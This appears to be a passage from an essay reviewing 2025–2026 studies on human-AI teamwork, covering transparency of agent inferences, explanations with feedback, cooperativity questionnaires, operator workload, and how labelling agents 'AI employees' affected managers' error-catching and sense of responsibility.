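The disagreement is about how much initiative an agent should take. A teammate works out what its partner is trying to do, asks when something is unclear and objects to a bad plan. A spreadsheet doesn't need to do any of this, because it doesn't have to interpret remarks like "School accounts done". An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can misinterpret them, so it needs some way to find out what its user meant, even if its makers call it a tool.

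However, showing people what a machine has inferred about them does not necessarily improve the work. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with a game in which players walked to one of several stations while an agent guessed their destination and fetched the right tool. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third could not see them. Among the 279 players analysed, the three groups needed about the same number of steps and about the same time, and their satisfaction scores did not differ significantly either. The paper's claim that players felt they were collaborating better comes from their written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked.

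The game left little room for improvement, since players could often tell what the agent believed from the way it moved. A database agent gives no such clues. But Amitai and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people trusted machines more when the machines announced their intentions, but performance did not improve significantly.

Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both, the pair tended to do better than either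 alone (+0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

The pattern fits the theory, because feedback is how people learn to predict where a machine will fail, but none of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain it. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, so people had little chance to learn this. The billing manager has a similar problem if she only hears about a wrong merge weeks later, when a customer complains.

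### Feeling like a team

Researchers often measure teamwork by asking people how it felt. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, April 2026) presents two questionnaires for this purpose, tested on 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which draws on the theory of joint activity, has 14 statements about whether the agent seemed, for example, to communicate its status, know its limits and respond to guidance. One is "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

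In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give one another limited hints about them. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules taken from human play, and with a program that had learned its own style. Average cooperativity scores were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the program that had learned its own style. The scale clearly separates the two programs. The small gap between the person and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because students found out which partners were human before filling in the questionnaire.

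Attig and colleagues also gave the cooperativity scale to 133 drivers who used Tesla's route planner and found that it still worked. They left out the teaming scale because the planner has too little agency to be part of a team. The result supports Shneiderman's side, since people can evidently judge the qualities that joint activity requires in something few people would call a teammate.

Neither scale measures performance. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether the scores relate to results or error rates, and they recommend that others do so. Scores on one part of the teaming scale hardly changed from partner to partner. Students rated their own contribution at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6 with the three partners, even though they rated the partners very differently.

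The manager could give high scores to an agent that was polite, explained its plan and reported its progress, even if it wrongly merged her tax-exempt accounts, because she wouldn't know about the mistake when she answered. A low score can also be misleading, since lower trust may be the correct response to what an agent reveals. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that more transparent AI systems communicated better, but people could trust them less and feel less successful because the transparency revealed that the AI's goals competed with theirs.

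People may also think of an agent as a teammate without finding it useful. In *Out of sync* (2026), students worked with one of two AI agents for five weeks. Those with the more supportive agent used words related to teammates and peers more often in their spoken reflections, but they rated their agent less helpful than the other group rated theirs. The sample was small, and using these words doesn't prove that the students saw the agent as a teammate.

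### Attention and accountability

An agent that reports, asks and negotiates takes up its user's time. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, which examines teams of people and several autonomous vehicles, cites a simulation in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate.

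Leaving coordination out of the design can also cause problems. Johnson and Vera give the example of the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers automated so heavily that it would almost sail itself. As of 2019, it sailed with about 55 people, a third of a frigate's crew. But the crew needed 18 months of training instead of six, and the Navy could use only experienced sailors. The ship also achieved only about a third as much of its mission as a frigate did, so it achieved no more per sailor. Johnson and Vera blame a failure to design for the crew's work, though they concede they have no data on how much effort went into designing for it.

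Calling agents "teammates" may cause problems of its own. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on charts of their staff or workflows. The researchers then asked managers to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had.

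Across all the managers, labelling the AI an "AI employee" rather than a "tool" had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. Among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors they caught by seven percentage points, or about 16%. It also made them 22 points more likely to ask for further review, and they assigned about nine points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI.

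The study found no overall effect, so this is weaker evidence than a general effect would be. The researchers could assign the labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to employers, and organisations that put agents on charts differ in other ways, such as size and enthusiasm for AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% fall for the study of more than 1,200 managers, which makes the effect sound more general than it was.

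Managers checked work most carefully when they believed that a person had done it, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, so the label did not simply make them treat the AI as they would treat a colleague. One manager said the usual question after an error by the company's agent, Kevin, was "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Kevin can't lose a bonus or learn from a reprimand, so blaming only Kevin leaves nobody responsible for preventing the next error.

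Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person responsible for its work, and setting review standards so that managers don't pass documents on unchecked. The wholesaler could do this without giving its agent a name or a job title. It could list the migration under the billing manager, describe the agent as software she runs, and still require it to show her examples before it merges any accounts.
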